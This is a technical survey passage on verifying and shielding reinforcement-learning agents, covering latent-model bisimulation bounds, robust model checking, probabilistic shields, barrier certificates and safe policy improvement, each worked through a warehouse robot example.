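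Bisimulation distance measures how differently two states behave under a fixed policy, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the largest difference between the two states in the value of any property that a suitable discounted logic can express, such as "reach the bench without a collision, with later arrivals counting for less". If the robot's starting state is at distance 0.05 from its latent counterpart, every discounted probability that the verifier computes from the latent state is within 0.05 of the true value. This bound holds for every specification written with the same labels, including those written after the model was trained.

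Computing this distance directly is intractable, but the local losses limit its average:

average distance ≤ (reward loss + γ · transition loss) / (1 − γ)

Both sides of the bound are averages over the states that the latent policy visits in the real environment. The proof is short if we ignore rewards. A real state and its latent counterpart have the same labels, so they can differ only in what happens next. At the next step, the model puts some probability on the wrong latent states, which adds at most the transition loss. Otherwise, the new real state is again paired with its latent counterpart, and in the long run the average distance D between such pairs is the same after a step as before it. Therefore D ≤ γ · (transition loss + D), and solving for D gives the bound.

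With zero reward loss, the bound takes these values:

| Transition loss | Bound at γ = 0.99 | Bound at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0999 |
| 0.001 | 0.099 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 9.99 |

The distance can never exceed 1, so a bound of 0.99 gives practically no information. A model that misplaces one per cent of the probability at each step can look excellent by ordinary standards and still support no guarantee. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 keeps the robot's reward close to the true satisfaction probability, but makes the bound about ten times weaker. For an undiscounted satisfaction probability, there is no bound.

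The bound is sometimes tighter. Suppose the latent model is perfect except that it predicts no collisions in the corridor. Its transition loss is about 0.001, so the bound at γ = 0.99 is 0.099. If the robot makes one trip after another, the discounted value of "eventually a collision" is about 0.090 in reality and 0 in the model, so the bound is nearly exact. For a single trip of 20 steps, the error in the satisfaction probability is 0.02, so the bound is about five times too large.

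The bound covers only the average error over all states, but a verifier usually reports the satisfaction probability at the start of a trip. The error in one state can be as large as the average divided by the fraction of time spent there. In the corridor, the start accounts for about one step in twenty, so the guarantee there is about twenty times weaker. To guarantee an error below 0.05 at the start, the transition loss must be below about 0.000025.

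### Two states that look the same to the model

A second bound limits how different two real states, s₁ and s₂, can be if the encoder gives them the same latent state:

distance(s₁, s₂) ≤ (reward loss + γ · transition loss) / (1 − γ) · (1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂))

Here ξ(s) is the fraction of time that the latent policy spends in state s. The factor on the right grows as either state becomes rarer.

Suppose the robot takes the shortcut once in a thousand trips, and the encoder merges two neighbouring positions there. A thousand trips take about 20,000 steps, and the robot passes each of these positions once, so the factor is about 40,000. With a transition loss of 0.001, the bound is nearly 4,000. Lowering it to 0.1 requires a transition loss of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The robot is in the shortcut with a forklift round the corner even less often, so the bound there is weaker.

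The guarantee is weakest where accidents happen, because a good policy rarely visits dangerous states. As the policy gets better at avoiding forklifts, the bound on the model's predictions about them gets looser. In a continuous environment, any exact state may have a frequency of zero, which makes the second bound infinite.

### What the guarantee assumes

Both bounds require the environment to be ergodic, which roughly means that a policy keeps returning to the same set of states, wherever it started. Tasks with repeated episodes satisfy this because each episode ends with a reset. Without resets, the guarantee covers only the states that the robot eventually enters and never leaves. If the robot breaks and is never repaired, those are the states after it breaks, and the guarantee doesn't cover what happened before.

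The encoder must also preserve the labels, and copying them into the bits ensures this. But the bounds take the labelling function as given, so neither loss would reveal the faulty bumper switch described earlier.

The policy must also stay fixed, because the losses change if the robot starts using the shortcut more often. Bounding the losses in advance for a changed policy requires further theory.

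### How many steps it takes to measure the losses

Delgrange and colleagues give a formula for the number of steps T after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimates of both losses have errors of at most ε:

T ≥ log(4/δ) / (2ε²)

The required number of steps, T, doesn't depend on the number of states, which is an advantage over the PAC bounds for learning a policy. With the values from the paper's experiments, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, about 33,400 steps are enough, or roughly 1,700 trips through the corridor. But at a discount factor of 0.99, an uncertainty of 0.01 in the transition loss adds 0.99 to the bound on the average distance. Reducing that to about 0.01 requires ε = 0.0001 and 334 million steps, or about 17 million trips. The proof also assumes that the steps are independent draws, but successive steps of one trip are closely related, so a real robot probably needs more.

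The formula also relies on an error estimate that is sometimes too high. At each step, the system calculates the error as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. Suppose the corridor's only randomness is a collision risk of 0.001 per step, and the model has this exactly right. The system still records an error of 0.001 at each step without a collision and 0.999 at each collision, which averages about 0.002. The formula therefore gives even a perfect model a bound of about 0.2.

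Delgrange and colleagues point out this sensitivity to randomness and expect the true transition loss to be lower in many cases. That is right for a random environment, but in a deterministic one only one next state is possible, so the estimate equals the true loss on average. Any remaining loss comes from the compression. Suppose the robot takes four steps to cross an area that the model represents as one latent state. That state doesn't record how far across the robot is, so the model's best prediction is that the robot leaves with probability 1/4 at each step. Its loss is 0.25 on each of the three steps when the robot stays and 0.75 on the step when it leaves, or 0.375 on average. More data can't reduce this. At γ = 0.99, the bound is about 37, although the model correctly predicts that the robot gets across.

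### Results on five control tasks

Both systems were tested on the same five small simulations from OpenAI's Gym collection. In CartPole, a moving cart balances a pole. In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine has to climb a hill, and in Acrobot, an arm with two joints has to swing its tip above a line. In LunarLander, the agent has to land a spacecraft, and in Pendulum, it has to swing a rod upright and keep it there. The table gives the Wasserstein version's results at a discount factor of 0.99, including the bound that the two losses place on the average distance.

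| Task | Numbers per state | Latent states | Reward loss | Transition loss | Bound | Gap in return | Computed failure value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 512 | 0.005 | 0.400 | 40 | 3.71 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 2 | 1,024 | 0.014 | 0.382 | 39 | 2.84 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 6 | 8,192 | 0.035 | 0.649 | 68 | 2.22 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 8 | 16,384 | 0.021 | 0.131 | 15 | 0.04 | 0.070 |
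| Pendulum | 3 | 8,192 | 0.027 | 0.540 | 56 | 4.33 | 0.035 |

Over 30 episodes of the real task, the distilled policies recovered the original policies' returns and sometimes exceeded them. Delgrange and colleagues suggest that distillation removes some erratic behaviour, because the new policy has to treat all states with the same bit string alike.

However, every bound in the table is far above 1, the largest possible distance, so none of them limits the error of the verifier's results. The variational version had the same problem, with transition losses between 0.2 and 0.6 in most runs. For properties based on labels, the 2021 paper's inequality multiplies the transition loss by γ/(1 − γ), which is 99 at this discount. The losses alone are therefore not generally upper bounds on the bisimulation distance, although the paper describes them that way.

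There is some independent reassurance in the gap in return, which is the difference between the discounted return in the real task and the one computed in the latent model. With rewards between −1/2 and 1/2, as the theory assumes, the two returns could differ by as much as 100, but the largest gap is 4.33. The models are therefore much better than their bounds suggest, at least for predicting the return from the start. However, the table shows favourable cases, because Delgrange and colleagues selected the model with the best combination of return and losses for each task.

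The last column comes from a time-to-failure check of whether the agent fails before the episode ends. In CartPole, failure means reaching an unsafe position or angle. In MountainCar and Acrobot, it means not reaching the goal in time, and in LunarLander, not landing safely. In Pendulum, it means ending the episode outside the safe region. These values are discounted, so an agent that is certain to fail at step 500 gets a value below 0.007. Acrobot's 0.002 therefore doesn't mean that two episodes in a thousand fail. Running the distilled policy many times and counting its failures would test these figures more directly.

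### Beyond small simulations

These tasks are tiny compared with a warehouse. Their states consist of two to eight numbers, and none uses a camera. Delgrange and colleagues note that images might require a specially tuned measure of reconstruction error. Each additional bit doubles the number of latent states and quadruples the number of possible transitions between them. Even after LunarLander's latent space was reduced to 14 bits to make verification more manageable, its 16,384 latent states allow 268 million transitions for a fixed policy.

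Delgrange wrote in 2026 that estimates of abstraction error are still conservative and often assume fixed data or a fully explored environment. Some work since 2023 has therefore focused on keeping the estimates valid while the policy changes, as *Deep SPI* does. Another approach is to have a language model write the small world model as a program.

Delgrange also points to work on hierarchical control, which combines verified local policies into a larger strategy. This seems the most promising way to handle large environments. The robot could have a separate model for each aisle, with a thousand or so latent states, instead of one model of the whole warehouse, and a planner could choose the order of the aisles. But the errors would add up along the route, so a trip through five aisles with a total error limit of 0.05 would allow an error of only about 0.01 per aisle.

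## Checking constraints on the learned model during training

Once the robot has a finite latent model, a verifier can check it while the robot is still learning. The computation is simple, but the model's probabilities are estimates and are least reliable for routes the robot has hardly tried.

### Computing the satisfaction probability

A latent model with four states illustrates the procedure. The robot starts at the depot, and each latent action covers ten steps of driving. One move through the shortcut ends at the bench with probability 0.85 and in a crash with probability 0.15. The corridor takes two moves, with a halfway point between them. Each move has a collision probability of 0.01, so the probability of a collision during the trip is about 0.02. In the product with the three-state automaton, four pairs matter: the depot and the halfway point are each paired with "under way", the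 bench with "done", and the crash with "failed".

The model checker solves its equations by repeated updates. It starts with the value 1 for the "done" pair and 0 for all the others, and then updates every pair that is still under way:

new value = the highest, over all actions, of Σ P(next pair | this pair, action) × old value of the next pair

| Update | Halfway point | Depot, via corridor | Depot, via shortcut | Depot, best |
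|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 × 0 = 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

After k updates, each value is the best probability of a successful delivery within k moves. The shortcut looks better after the first update because the corridor trip takes more than one move. The third update changes nothing, so the checker stops. To check a given policy instead of finding the best one, the checker averages over the policy's choices. A half-trained policy that takes each route half the time gets 0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.915, which would fail a requirement of 0.95.

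If the robot can wait in the same state, the values approach the answer without ever reaching it. Each intermediate value is too low, so stopping early only understates the chance of success. But if the checker computes the collision probability the same way, starting from 0, stopping early understates the danger.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by checking an upper bound on the risk. If the crash is assigned a risk of 1, the bench 0, the halfway point 0.01 and the depot 0.02, one update via the corridor gives the depot 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199. This doesn't exceed the assigned 0.02, and the halfway point also stays within its assigned value. If no value rises under an update, the assigned numbers are valid upper bounds, however they were obtained.

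### What four clean trips prove

All these results depend on the probabilities in the model. Suppose the robot has driven through the shortcut four times without a collision, which happens with probability 0.85⁴, or 52 per cent. The obvious estimate of the collision rate is then zero. A checker that uses this estimate gives the shortcut a satisfaction probability of 1, compared with 0.98 for the corridor, and recommends the more dangerous route.

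Four clean trips are in fact compatible with a very high collision rate. If the rate is p, the probability of n clean trips in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 0.05:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 4 this is 0.53. Even if the shortcut caused a collision on 53 per cent of trips, one robot in twenty would complete four trips without a collision.

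| Clean trips in a row | Estimated collision rate | 95 per cent upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.26 |
| 30 | 0 | 0.095 |
| 59 | 0 | 0.0495 |
| 299 | 0 | 0.00997 |

To certify a collision rate below 0.05, the robot therefore needs 59 trips without a collision, the smallest n for which 0.95ⁿ is below 0.05. The real shortcut would pass this test about once in 15,000 attempts, and 59 trips through it would cause about nine collisions. Even the corridor has only a 30 per cent chance of passing. With one collision the robot needs 93 trips in total, and with two it needs 124. The designer must also fix the number of trips in advance, because a robot that recalculates the bound after every trip and stops once the bound falls below 0.05 will certify a dangerous route more than one time in twenty.

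### Checking the worst model that fits the data

An interval MDP replaces each transition probability with a range that the data support. It belongs to the class of robust MDPs, which allow any set of possible probabilities. The checker makes the same updates as before, but for each action it uses the probabilities within the ranges that give the lowest value.

Suppose the robot has also made 1,000 trips through the corridor, with 20 collisions. The upper bound on the corridor's collision rate is then about 0.029. The robust values are 0.97 for the corridor and 0.47 for the shortcut, so the checker now selects the corridor. An optimistic checker, which uses the most favourable probabilities, would still select the shortcut.

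The number of samples needed depends on how the designer calculates the ranges. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use an exact interval with an upper and a lower limit, which needs 72 clean trips instead of 59. In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) use Hoeffding's inequality because it is simple, which would raise the number to 738. They note that tighter intervals are possible.

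All the ranges in a model have to be right at the same time, so the designer must divide the permitted 5 per cent chance of error among them. For a thousand ranges, this increases the number of clean samples needed per range only from 72 to 207.

Splitting a route into many states greatly increases the number of trips needed to check it. If the model has ten separate positions in the shortcut, then after 59 clean trips the upper bound on the collision probability at each position is about 0.05. The worst model that fits all ten ranges has a collision probability of 0.05 at every position, which gives 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent, for the whole trip. The same 59 trips would give a bound of about 5 per cent if the model treated the route as a single state. Bringing the worst case for ten positions down to 5 per cent would take about 585 clean trips, and dividing the 5 per cent chance of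 error among the positions would raise that number further. A coarse latent model therefore has a statistical advantage, as long as it doesn't merge states that differ in risk.

The ranges also have two limitations. First, data alone can never show that a transition is impossible, so the designer must either list the possible transitions or supply a minimum probability that every real transition exceeds. If the designer forgets to list collisions as a possible outcome in the shortcut, the model has no range for them. Second, the ranges don't account for an encoder that merges an empty aisle with one where a forklift is approaching. More data will only narrow the range around the average of the two collision probabilities, which is wrong for both aisles. The abstraction bound covers this kind of error, but in the published experiments it was far too loose to help.

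### Shields

If a verifier checks only complete policies, the robot can still do something dangerous between checks. A shield is a program between the learner and the motors that blocks individual actions whose computed risk is too high. In a common design, the shield computes risk over the next h steps. It allows an action if the robot, acting as safely as possible afterwards, can still avoid a collision during those steps with probability at least 1 − θ. If no action meets this threshold, the shield allows those whose risk is close to the lowest available.

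With θ = 0.05 and the true probabilities, the shield allows the corridor and blocks the shortcut. With the best guess after four clean trips, it allows both, so the wrong model leaves the robot unprotected on the shortcut, where it needs the shield.

The shield needs a model of only the part of the environment that affects safety, so the model can leave out parcel weights and delivery rewards. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives strict guarantees throughout learning, but it requires the exact transition probabilities for this part. Most shields enforce only the "avoid" half of the robot's task, so they would allow the robot to stay in the depot forever. Galesloot and colleagues use the full formula, "not unsafe until target".

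#### A limit on each action is not a limit on the trip

Suppose a robot passes three junctions, and at each it can turn quickly, with a 4 per cent collision risk, or slowly, with none. A shield with θ = 0.05 checks each quick turn on the assumption that the robot will drive slowly afterwards, so it allows all three. Three quick turns carry a total collision risk of 1 − 0.96³, or 11.5 per cent. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) points out that standard probabilistic shields have this defect and do not guarantee any particular level of safety, even with a perfect model.

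They also prove that no shield of the usual kind can both guarantee a probability limit and avoid interfering with any policy that meets it. In a warehouse version of their example, a coin toss sends the robot into one of two aisles. In either aisle, driving fast always causes a crash and driving slowly never does, and the permitted crash probability is 0.5. A policy that drives fast in only one aisle is within the limit, but a policy that drives fast in both always crashes. When the robot is in the left aisle, the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done in the right one. To guarantee the limit, it must forbid fast driving in at least one aisle, so it interferes with the permitted policy that drives fast only there.

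Heck and colleagues offer several compromises. A pessimistic shield uses the worst case for everything it cannot observe. It is safe, but in their experiments it allowed only the same actions as a shield that permits no risk. Another shield starts out strict and gradually permits more behaviour as it processes records of past decisions, without ever exceeding the overall limit. It was much more permissive, but may need many records.

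Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve the problem with a risk budget. The robot starts a trip with a budget of 0.05, and at every step it must divide the budget among the possible next states so that their average doesn't exceed what it had. A crash requires a budget of 1. After a quick turn at the first junction, the remaining budget is (0.05 − 0.04) / 0.96, or about 0.01, so the shield blocks a second quick turn. In the example with two aisles, the robot must assign its budget before the coin toss, which gives the shield the information it would otherwise lack. They prove that the shield allows exactly the policies that are safe under the worst model in the set.

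#### Results with learned models

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested their shield on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and the game Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. Shields built from best-guess probabilities often earned high rewards, but at small and moderate sample sizes they often missed the required safety level. The robust shields always met it, except with very few samples, when no robust shield could. With somewhat more samples, they still earned low rewards. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes. On their own, 15 episodes without a failure only show that the failure rate is below 0.18, so the case for these shields depends more on the proof than on the tests.

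In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to Delgrange's, in which the agent learns the model, the shield and the policy together. The agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Every 1,000 episodes, the program updates its probability ranges and computes a new shield with PRISM. They tested the method in five environments with 202 to 2,000 states and repeated each run 100 times.

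In one experiment, the agent collects rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well. Without a shield, the final policy crashed in 99.2 per cent of episodes, despite a penalty for crashing. With the adaptive shield, the crash rate fell to about 4 per cent, and the average reward fell from 30.4 to 8.3. A shield with the true probabilities had a similar crash rate, 4.5 per cent, but a reward of 19.9. Not knowing the probabilities therefore reduced the reward by more than half at a similar level of safety.

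How far the shield looks ahead can matter just as much. In a crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, then follows it for 100 steps. With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the final policy took the riskier road and had a 40.1 per cent chance of failure, the same as without a shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, it took the safe road and never failed.

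Robust shields did not always give safer policies. In an aircraft task, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of episodes, although θ was 0.05. The agent had found a mediocre route early and used it often, so it had good data about that route, which looked safer than the unexplored alternatives. The shield then kept the agent on it. The default ranges in these experiments have no statistical guarantee. Ranges with a guarantee needed more data and were sometimes still too wide to be useful at the end of training.

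### When the shield prevents learning

A worst-case shield cannot distinguish an action known to be dangerous from one that nobody has tried. After four clean trips, the shortcut's worst-case risk is 0.53, so a shield with θ = 0.05 blocks it. The robot then collects no more data there, and the risk estimate stays at 0.53 forever, even if the shortcut is perfectly safe.

Brorholt and colleagues observed this in practice. Before the first update nearly every action looks unsafe, so the shield mostly falls back on the least risky ones. When they restricted exploration to permitted actions, the agent stopped trying new ones once it had an acceptable route, and in two of the environments it missed better routes. They address this by letting the agent ignore the shield on 5 per cent of steps and choose at random from all actions. A 20-step corridor trip then includes one unprotected step on average.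 This may be acceptable in a simulator, but among real forklifts it removes much of the protection the shield is meant to provide.

An optimistic shield is less restrictive because it blocks an action only when the data show it is dangerous. Brorholt and colleagues suggest starting with such a shield and tightening it later. In the warehouse, this would mean discovering the shortcut's danger through collisions. It seems better to collect the missing data another way, such as with a camera that records when forklifts cross the shortcut. A strict shield also blocks the uncertain regions where Delgrange wants the verifier to send the robot for more data. His design therefore needs a separate rule for how much risk the robot may take to gather information.

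### Shields without an explicit model

All the shields with statistical guarantees above use finite models whose states the designer supplies, so they don't also have to learn an encoder. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that existing shields based on learned latent representations generally lack finite-sample guarantees. A shield that counts collisions in simulated trips inherits any error in the model.

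A shield can also learn the risk directly. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the probability that a manoeuvre of several steps will end safely. The network learns from safety signals that cover only one step ahead, and it needs no complete model of the environment. In LogiCity, a simulated city, training was considerably safer than with a one-step shield, and the agent performed its task equally well. With this method, the robot's shield would estimate the risk of "drive through the shortcut" as a single decision. However, nothing checks the network's estimate in the way that a model checker's result can be checked.

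In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) use a model to choose among the safe actions, whereas many shields pick one at random or switch to a fixed fallback. In grid worlds, even a short prediction was sometimes enough to find the best path. The shield's hard guarantees depend on a safe simulation of the environment.

### Certificates for continuous states

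A model checker needs a finite list of states, but a robot's position and speed are continuous. Safety can be proved without such a list by using a certificate, which is a function of the state with properties that imply safety. Proving that the function has these properties is enough to prove safety.

A barrier function h is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a robot that acts in discrete steps, the condition is that in every safe state some action achieves

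h(next state) ≥ λ · h(current state)

where λ is between 0 and 1. If the robot must stay 0.2 metres from the shelves, h can be its clearance minus 0.2. With λ = 0.8, the robot may use up at most a fifth of its remaining margin at each step. From a margin of 0.5 metres it can go to 0.4 and then 0.32, but never below 0.

The corresponding tool for random environments is a supermartingale, a function whose average value after the next step is never higher than its current value. If the function is never negative and is at least 1 in every collision state, its value at the start is an upper bound on the collision probability. The risk values in the earlier four-state model (0.02 at the depot, 0.01 halfway, 0 at the bench and 1 for a crash) are a small example. A table can't list every state when states are continuous, so a neural network represents the function instead.

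The network is trained on sampled states until it appears to meet the conditions. A checker then searches for a state where they fail. The checker is often an SMT solver, a program that looks for values that satisfy a logical formula. If it finds a failing state, that state is added to the training data and the process repeats. If it proves that there is none, the certificate holds for the whole region, however the network was trained. The proof still assumes that the equations for the robot's motion are correct.

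The checker limits this method. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) notes that SMT solvers perform worse as the number of state variables grows, and that some return false counterexamples, which prolong training. It describes a 2025 method for continuous-time random systems that is demonstrated only on two-dimensional examples. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) notes that a valid barrier function is often hard to find, and uses a statistical bound on prediction errors instead.

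Another way to handle larger systems is to accept a weaker guarantee. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) describes work that drops the SMT solver and derives a statistical guarantee from the training samples. For some of these methods, the number of samples doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. But the conditions may fail in a small part of the state space. A guarantee that covers 99.9 per cent of states could still omit every state in which a forklift is about to enter the shortcut.

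In *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, Mitsch prefers to keep the neural network out of the main proof. Tools that analyse a network together with its environment typically cover seconds at most, which is of little use for a flight of several hours. Mitsch proposes proving that every controller within certain limits is safe indefinitely, and separately checking that the network stays within them. During operation, monitors derived from the proof check whether the environment still behaves as the model assumes, and switch to a fallback controller if it doesn't.

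### Widening the margin by the measured error

If the robot learns its equations of motion from data, a barrier condition that is met in the model can fail in reality. The remedy is to demand a larger margin. Ambadkar, Chudiwal and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Multi-Step Predictive Shielding*, describe RAMPS, a shield that does this. It first collects data, fits a linear model (if necessary in a larger set of learned features) and measures the model's one-step prediction errors on data that it did not use for fitting. If nearly all errors are below ε, a simple version of the barrier condition becomes

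predicted h(next state) ≥ λ · h(current state) + ε

Suppose the robot's margin is 0.5 metres, λ is 0.8 and the model's error is at most 0.05 metres. The real margin at the next step must be at least 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 metres, so the predicted margin must be at least 0.45 metres to allow for the largest possible error.

An inaccurate model leaves the robot fewer allowed actions. In an aisle with a margin of 0.5 metres on each side, a model error of 0.2 metres would require a predicted margin of 0.6 metres on both sides, which no action can achieve. RAMPS then uses a backup policy that doesn't have the same guarantee.

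RAMPS applies the condition over up to five steps, because an action may take time to affect safety. A motor changes a pendulum's speed at once but its angle only a step later, so a shield that checks only one step ahead cannot prevent the angle from exceeding its limit. The required margin grows with each predicted step as errors accumulate. At each step, RAMPS searches for the longest horizon that has a safe sequence of actions, and executes the first action of the sequence that changes the learner's choice least. This took less than half a millisecond on average in the reported tests.

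The table gives the average number of safety violations during training for four simulated bodies. The three other methods treat violations as a quantity to keep low, and the first row shows the best of them for each body.

| Method | Hopper | Cheetah | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of three cost-based methods | 620 | 122 | 1,221 | 172 |
| RAMPS with the PPO learning algorithm | 172 | 26 | 111 | 154 |
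| RAMPS with the SAC learning algorithm | 49 | 21 | 242 | 11 |

The improvement is large for the first three bodies. For the humanoid, whose state has 348 numbers, it depends heavily on the learning algorithm, and with PPO the result is hardly better than that of the best competing method. In the most informative test, removing the extra margin for model error let violations continue throughout training, so the shield needed a measurement of that error to succeed.

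RAMPS guarantees safety as long as a safe sequence of actions exists at every step and the model's error stays below ε, but it has no certificate for the whole state space. The first condition held on more than 98 per cent of steps. The second is much harder to guarantee over many steps, because the chance of exceeding ε adds up. If ε is the 99th percentile of 10,000 measured errors, the formula in the paper allows a failure probability of about 0.047 per step. The guaranteed probability of staying safe is then about 5 per cent for a 20-step trip through the corridor, and after 22 steps there is no guarantee. The experimental results are far better than this, but they are not proofs.

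*Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) similarly widens its margin by the model's largest error multiplied by the certificate's maximum rate of change. It also estimates both quantities from data, so its stability theorem depends on measurements that could miss the worst case.

### Which method fits which part of the problem

| Method | Required knowledge | Scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
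| Robust model checking | Finite states, possible transitions, samples of every relevant action | Thousands of states | Lower bound on the satisfaction probability, with a chosen confidence |
| Shield on a robust model | The same, for the part that affects safety | Up to 2,000 states in Brorholt and colleagues' tests | Limit on the risk of each action, or of the whole trip if it tracks a budget |
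| Certificate with a complete proof | Equations of motion for the whole region | Usually a few dimensions | Safety from every certified starting state, or a bound on the risk |
| RAMPS | A learned linear model and its measured error | 348 dimensions | Safety while the error bound holds and a safe action exists |

Ambadkar and colleagues put the practical limit for current formal techniques at about ten dimensions. A method that checks only the next few steps and accepts a conditional guarantee can handle far more, such as the humanoid's 348. Such a check can keep a robot away from a shelf it can already detect, but a five-step lookahead can't account for a forklift that will cross the shortcut on step eight.

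The warehouse therefore needs two of these methods. A robust model checker can choose the route using a coarse model with one or a few states per aisle, so that 59 clean trips, rather than 585, are enough to certify an aisle. A barrier function with a margin for model error can handle steering within the aisle, where the robot's motion is fairly regular and the robot can measure its prediction errors at every step.

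## Keeping the error estimate valid as the policy and the world change

Every error estimate so far describes one policy in one warehouse, so it can become wrong as soon as the robot's policy or the forklifts' behavior changes. A policy change is easier to handle because the learner causes it and can limit its size. The warehouse changes without notice, and the robot has to infer this from its own prediction errors.

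### Two ways a policy update can fail

*Deep SPI* (Delgrange et al.) describes two failures that can occur when a learner improves its policy with a learned model. One is the out-of-trajectory problem, which the robot faces at the shortcut, where the model's errors barely affect the average loss. A planner that searches this model for the best policy tends to favor actions whose outcomes the model overestimates. If the model were too pessimistic about the shortcut, the robot would stay away and never correct the error.

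The other failure, which they call a confounding policy update, involves the encoder. A robot that always takes the corridor drives past the entrance of the shortcut on every trip. A forklift in the shortcut doesn't change how those trips end, so the encoder can map both situations, with and without the forklift, to the same latent state without losing accuracy. Once the policy starts turning into the shortcut, the difference matters, but the latent policy cannot react to it.

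They illustrate this with a small maze. The agent lands in a top branch with probability 0.8 and in a bottom branch with probability 0.2. In either branch it walks along five cells and earns 1 for each move to the right. In the last cell it can also move up, which earns about 5.3 in the top branch and costs about 47 in the bottom one. At a discount factor of 0.99, these are the returns:

| Policy in the last cell | Return |
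|---|---|
| Up in the top branch, right in the bottom branch | 8.0 |
| Right in both | 4.8 |
| Up in both | −1.1 |

As long as the agent moves right in both branches, the two last cells have the same value, so it is reasonable for an encoder to merge them. If the agent then tries moving up three times, it has a 51 per cent chance of landing in the top branch all three times and seeing only the good outcome. If it then switches to moving up while the two cells are still merged, its return falls from 4.8 to −1.1.

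### Safe policy improvement from counts

Safe policy improvement (SPI) aims for updates that cannot make a policy much worse. The classical methods work on a fixed dataset and a finite set of states. They use counts of each action in each state to define a set of plausible MDPs, much like the ranges used in robust model checking. The algorithm then looks for the policy with the highest return in the estimated model, but accepts it only if it performs at least as well as the old policy in every plausible MDP, within a small tolerance.

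The robot's old policy is to take the corridor. After four clean trips through the shortcut, the plausible models include one with a collision rate of 0.53, so the algorithm rejects the shortcut. After 59 clean trips, the highest plausible collision rate is about 0.05, and the algorithm would accept the shortcut only with a tolerance of roughly 0.03. SPI's guarantee is relative to the old policy, so if the robot had started with a policy that crashes on 15 per cent of trips, SPI would guarantee only that the new policy wouldn't be much worse.

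These methods need many samples of every action in every state. A 2019 variant relaxes this requirement by copying the old policy where there are too few samples and improving it only elsewhere. But it still needs an enormous number of samples, and sample counts become meaningless with camera images because the robot hardly ever sees exactly the same image twice.

### The Deep SPI bound

*Deep SPI* replaces the counts with two things that a learner can control in a large environment: the average model losses under the old policy, and how far the new policy departs from the old one. Its central inequality limits the difference between the new policy's return in the environment and in the world model:

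gap ≤ T · (L_R/γ + K · L_P) / (1/D − γ)

- T is the average length of an episode under the old policy, here 20 steps.
- L_R and L_P are the reward loss and the transition loss, measured on the old policy's data.
- K limits how much the value of a latent state can change with its position in the latent space. For a finite latent space, the general formula gives 200 times the largest reward at γ = 0.99. For the robot, whose trips earn between 0 and 1, K = 1 is enough.
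- D is the largest factor by which the update raises the probability of any action in any state.

The denominator has to be positive, so D must stay below 1/γ. At a discount factor of 0.99, no action's probability may rise by more than about 1 per cent in one update. Even below that limit, the bound deteriorates quickly:

| Largest increase of any action | T / (1/D − γ) | Weighted loss needed for a gap of 0.05 |
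|---|---|---|
| none | 2,000 | 0.000025 |
| 0.5 per cent | 3,980 | 0.000013 |
| 0.9 per cent | 18,500 | 0.0000027 |
| 1 per cent | 202,000 | 0.00000025 |
| 1.02 per cent | no bound | – |

The weighted loss is the bracketed expression in the inequality. The first row repeats the fixed-policy requirement from the section on learning a world model. An update of half a per cent roughly doubles that requirement. The smallest transition loss in that section's five control tasks was 0.131, about ten thousand times too large.

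The shortcut shows how the inequality is meant to work. Take the earlier example of a robot that uses the shortcut on one trip in a thousand, with a model that is perfect except that it predicts no collisions there. The model's errors add up to 0.15 over each shortcut trip, and multiplying the average loss by T gives the total per average trip. With D = 1.005, the bound and the true gap are as follows:

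| Share of trips through the shortcut | Bound on the gap | True gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.00014 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.30 | 0.0014 |
| 1 in 10 | 3.0 | 0.014 |

If each update raises the shortcut's probability by the full half per cent, it takes about 1,250 updates to go from one trip in a thousand to one in two. The robot collects new data after each update, so the measured loss grows along with its use of the shortcut. The bound passes 0.05 after about 100 updates, while the robot still takes the shortcut on only one trip in 600, so a designer who stops then avoids the trap. A robot that never takes the shortcut cannot start taking it, because the theorem also requires the new policy to use the same set of actions as the old one.

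But measuring the loss takes a lot of data. If the robot takes the shortcut on one trip in 600, it collides there about once in 4,000 trips, so it has to make thousands of trips between updates to notice the problem. Delgrange and colleagues also derive how many samples a statistical guarantee requires. For a ratio of 1.005, an error of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, the formula in their proof gives about 850 billion steps for a single policy update.

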